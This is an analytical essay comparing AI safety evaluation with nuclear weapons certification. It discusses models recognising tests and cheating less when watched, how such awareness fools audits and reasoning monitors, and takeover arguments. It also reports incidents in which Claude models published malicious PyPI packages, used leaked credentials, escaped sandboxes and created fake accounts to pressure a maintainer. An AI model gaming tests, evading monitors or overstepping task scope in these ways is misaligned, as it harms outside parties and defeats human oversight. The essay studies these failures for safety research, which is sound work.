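| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
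| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Testing Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have underestimated its cheating on this task about fivefold. The model also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, which suggests it had become better at avoiding obvious traps rather than more honest in general. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

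Anthropic looks for signs that its models know they are being tested, both in their internal activity and in what they write. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the internal activity connects awareness of a test to a real choice. cheema reports that 43 percent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results for its effect.

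How much awareness spoils a set of tests depends on how reliable it is. Suppose that a system with a bad goal always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 60 percent of the time when it does not:

| How often it suspects a test | Chance that one test exposes it | Chance that 100 tests expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 96% | 2.4% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 6% |

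Even if the system recognized 96 percent of tests as tests, a hundred tests would probably catch it, as long as its mistakes were independent. But they may not be, because the tests that fool it might all resemble everyday work, while every test that offers a chance to seize power looks suspicious.

OpenAI says that replaying real conversations seems to significantly reduce models' awareness that they are being tested, but this method can't show how a model handles rare situations. Testers have to invent rare and dangerous opportunities, and a model may recognize the invented ones as tests. Apollo Research (2026), an AI evaluation organization, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

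Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

In 2026 Anthropic also found the opposite error. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and still connected. Anthropic published a long assessment of the incidents in September.

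The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It planned to do this by publishing a package of harmful code on PyPI, the online library that supplies most Python software. To register an account, it tried to use credentials for payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

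The model's written reasoning kept calling all this a simulation. Anthropic first took that at face value, and in July described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew this explanation because of several experiments:

- It showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in only 1 percent of its actions.
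- It reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time either way.
- It inserted an unambiguous statement that the server was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

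Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

The other incidents differed from this one. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake. The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

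A separate incident occurred in July, during a UK AISI test with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

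OpenAI had a similar problem when a test agent escaped its sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post from the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats such cases mainly as failures of containment. Better containment would have prevented the harm, but it would not have changed what the models were willing to do, which is the question here.

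Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend counting a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that everything is simulated. In their reconstructions of the July test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

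The same uncertainty applies when results improve. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize the test. A weapons designer whose new part performs better in an experiment doesn't face this question, because a part cannot recognize a test.

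In these incidents, the models were trying to finish a task without enough regard for who got hurt. This behavior also fits neither of the two goal hypotheses that developers might have been comparing, because the models weren't following their instructions as intended and there was no sign that they sought power. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope, so this was the equivalent of a failure mode missing from a weapon's watch list.

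### Systems that change within months

The laboratories can spend ten years on a problem because the warhead will still be there when they solve it. AI models don't stay in use for nearly as long. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The company was already testing successors to Mythos 5 when it published its September assessment, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. peralice wrote that models often kept cheating when it was obvious that they were in a test, and Fable 5.2 broke that pattern four days later.

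AI developers do have some advantages over weapons designers. A stored model does not age as plutonium does. Developers can release exactly the model they tested, which is impossible with a warhead because the test destroys it. They also produce new models quickly, and each one gives them another chance to make predictions and check them.

But certifying a model would not be enough even if the model never changed, because its own recent actions can change what it does next. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

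Research can keep up with new models better if it studies training methods rather than individual models. Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning on a separate test. If that relationship holds for later models, the work will remain useful after Mythos 5 is replaced. Developers also have some choice over how quickly they replace models. Those who complain that they have too little time to study their models also release the next ones, although competition would put any developer that slowed down alone at a disadvantage.

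### When a wrong judgment does harm

An AI system that developers wrongly trust may do damage while they still think nothing is wrong. If a laboratory director wrongly certifies a warhead, the result is usually a weapon that doesn't work. This could matter a great deal in a war, and might weaken deterrence if an enemy found out, but otherwise the warhead sits unused in its silo. The exception is a weapon that could explode in an accident, which is why the laboratories assess safety separately.

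This changes the value of having many copies. Suppose that each of ten weapons has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. At least one of them will almost certainly work, which may be all the military needs. Now suppose that each of ten AI runs has an independent 10 percent chance of doing something disastrous. The chance that none of them does is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35 percent. With a hundred runs, it is almost zero. Copies of a model are not independent either, since they share its faults, as weapons of one type can. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs attacked the same real company. If the 9 in 43 rate from UK AISI's test applied independently to ten more runs, there would be about a 90 percent chance that at least one of them took an unsanctioned action affecting real people.

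Certifying a warhead requires showing that it will do one thing when fired, whereas trusting an AI system with opportunities to cause serious harm requires confidence about what it will not do. That confidence has to hold across a very large number of runs, so even a low failure rate can be too high.

AI failures that stop short of catastrophe are visible, whereas a dud warhead would go unnoticed and its designers would learn nothing from it. Developers learned more about recklessness from the 2026 incidents than from all their earlier audits, and could begin fixing it.

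### Copying, rerunning and raising the stakes

AI developers can also investigate a failure in ways that weapons designers never could. When the W80 failed in the cold, nobody could go back to the moment before the explosion, change one condition and see what happened. Anthropic came close to doing this with Mythos 5 by restarting copies of it partway through the incident and giving them different evidence.

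Rerunning a model can also show that a good result was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the internet was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns from edited versions of the transcript. We can't tell from a single nuclear test or real-world incident how often the same situation would have ended differently.

The method has weaknesses. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, so the situation no longer quite matched the original. A rerun also starts from a transcript that already contains misconduct, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

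Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying on many imperfect checks and argues that a system of roughly human ability would find it hard to evade them all at once. The system would have to plan harm without any sign of it in its internal activity or written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones. The essay also says there had been essentially no natural case in which thorough testing clearly could not have caught a misaligned model.

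The incidents count against this argument, though they don't refute it. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. A test with a misconfigured exercise might have done so, but someone had to think of it, and the company added one only after the real incident. One of its newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

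Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that none of this covers the decisive case, when an AI has a real chance to take over. They write that training an AI to refuse a fake chance works only on one "dumb enough to be fooled". A more capable AI that recognizes a real chance is a different system in a different situation. They make the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

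*Putting up Bumpers* relies on two main assumptions, that ordinary training can align a system and that the checks will expose one that is not aligned. It concedes that both are likely to start failing once systems reason much better than people. Its author hopes that by then, trustworthy systems of about human ability will have automated much of the safety research. So the two sides largely agree that today's checks won't work on a superintelligence, but they disagree about whether earlier AI systems can provide better ones in time.

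Developers could also approach the decisive case gradually, by giving a system slightly more access or authority each time, watching what it does, and stopping at the first bad sign. Each extrapolation would then be smaller. This approach should work well against recklessness, because a reckless system doesn't wait for a good opportunity. Mythos 5, for example, behaved badly when all it stood to gain was the answer to an exercise.

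Extrapolating from a system's record works less well if the system is patient and behaves perfectly until it could win. Its record will look the same at every step and then change all at once, like a weapon's performance at a cliff. Designers can sometimes calculate where a weapon's cliff is, but the AI system's threshold depends on its own estimate of its chances of winning.

That estimate can be wrong, however, which is the best argument for raising the stakes slowly. The models of 2026 misjudged whether they were on the real internet. If thousands of copies of a power-seeking system had judgment that poor, at least one would probably act too early, while people could still stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that later systems will make fewer such mistakes. That is likely, so gradual steps protect people most with early systems and steadily less with more capable ones.

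### What more research could narrow

Research on evaluation awareness could make progress soonest, because the models to be studied already exist. Researchers could run a large set of tasks with and without signs of a test, and publish how much the models' behavior changes and in which direction. Cheema asks Anthropic to report this kind of effect. Developers could then correct their test results for ordinary faults such as cheating, or stop relying on tests that a model recognizes. But if a test gave a model a chance to seize power, they would have no real-world figure to compare the result with.

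A theory that links a model's behavior in one situation to its behavior in others would help more, but it is much further off. Interpretability might supply part of it. The most convincing sign of progress would be a series of correct forecasts of how new models behave in kinds of situations that earlier models never faced. Even a long series would leave the same last step that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but people could better judge how large that step is.

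More research into models cannot by itself slow the pace at which new ones replace them or make a wrong judgment harmless. Developers and governments could agree to release new models more slowly, and Anthropic says it supports doing this in a coordinated and verifiable way. Better containment and monitoring would limit what a wrongly trusted system could do, at least as long as it isn't capable enough to defeat them. No safe experiment can show how a model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do serious harm, so a developer who can't justify trusting the model with that opportunity has to withhold it.
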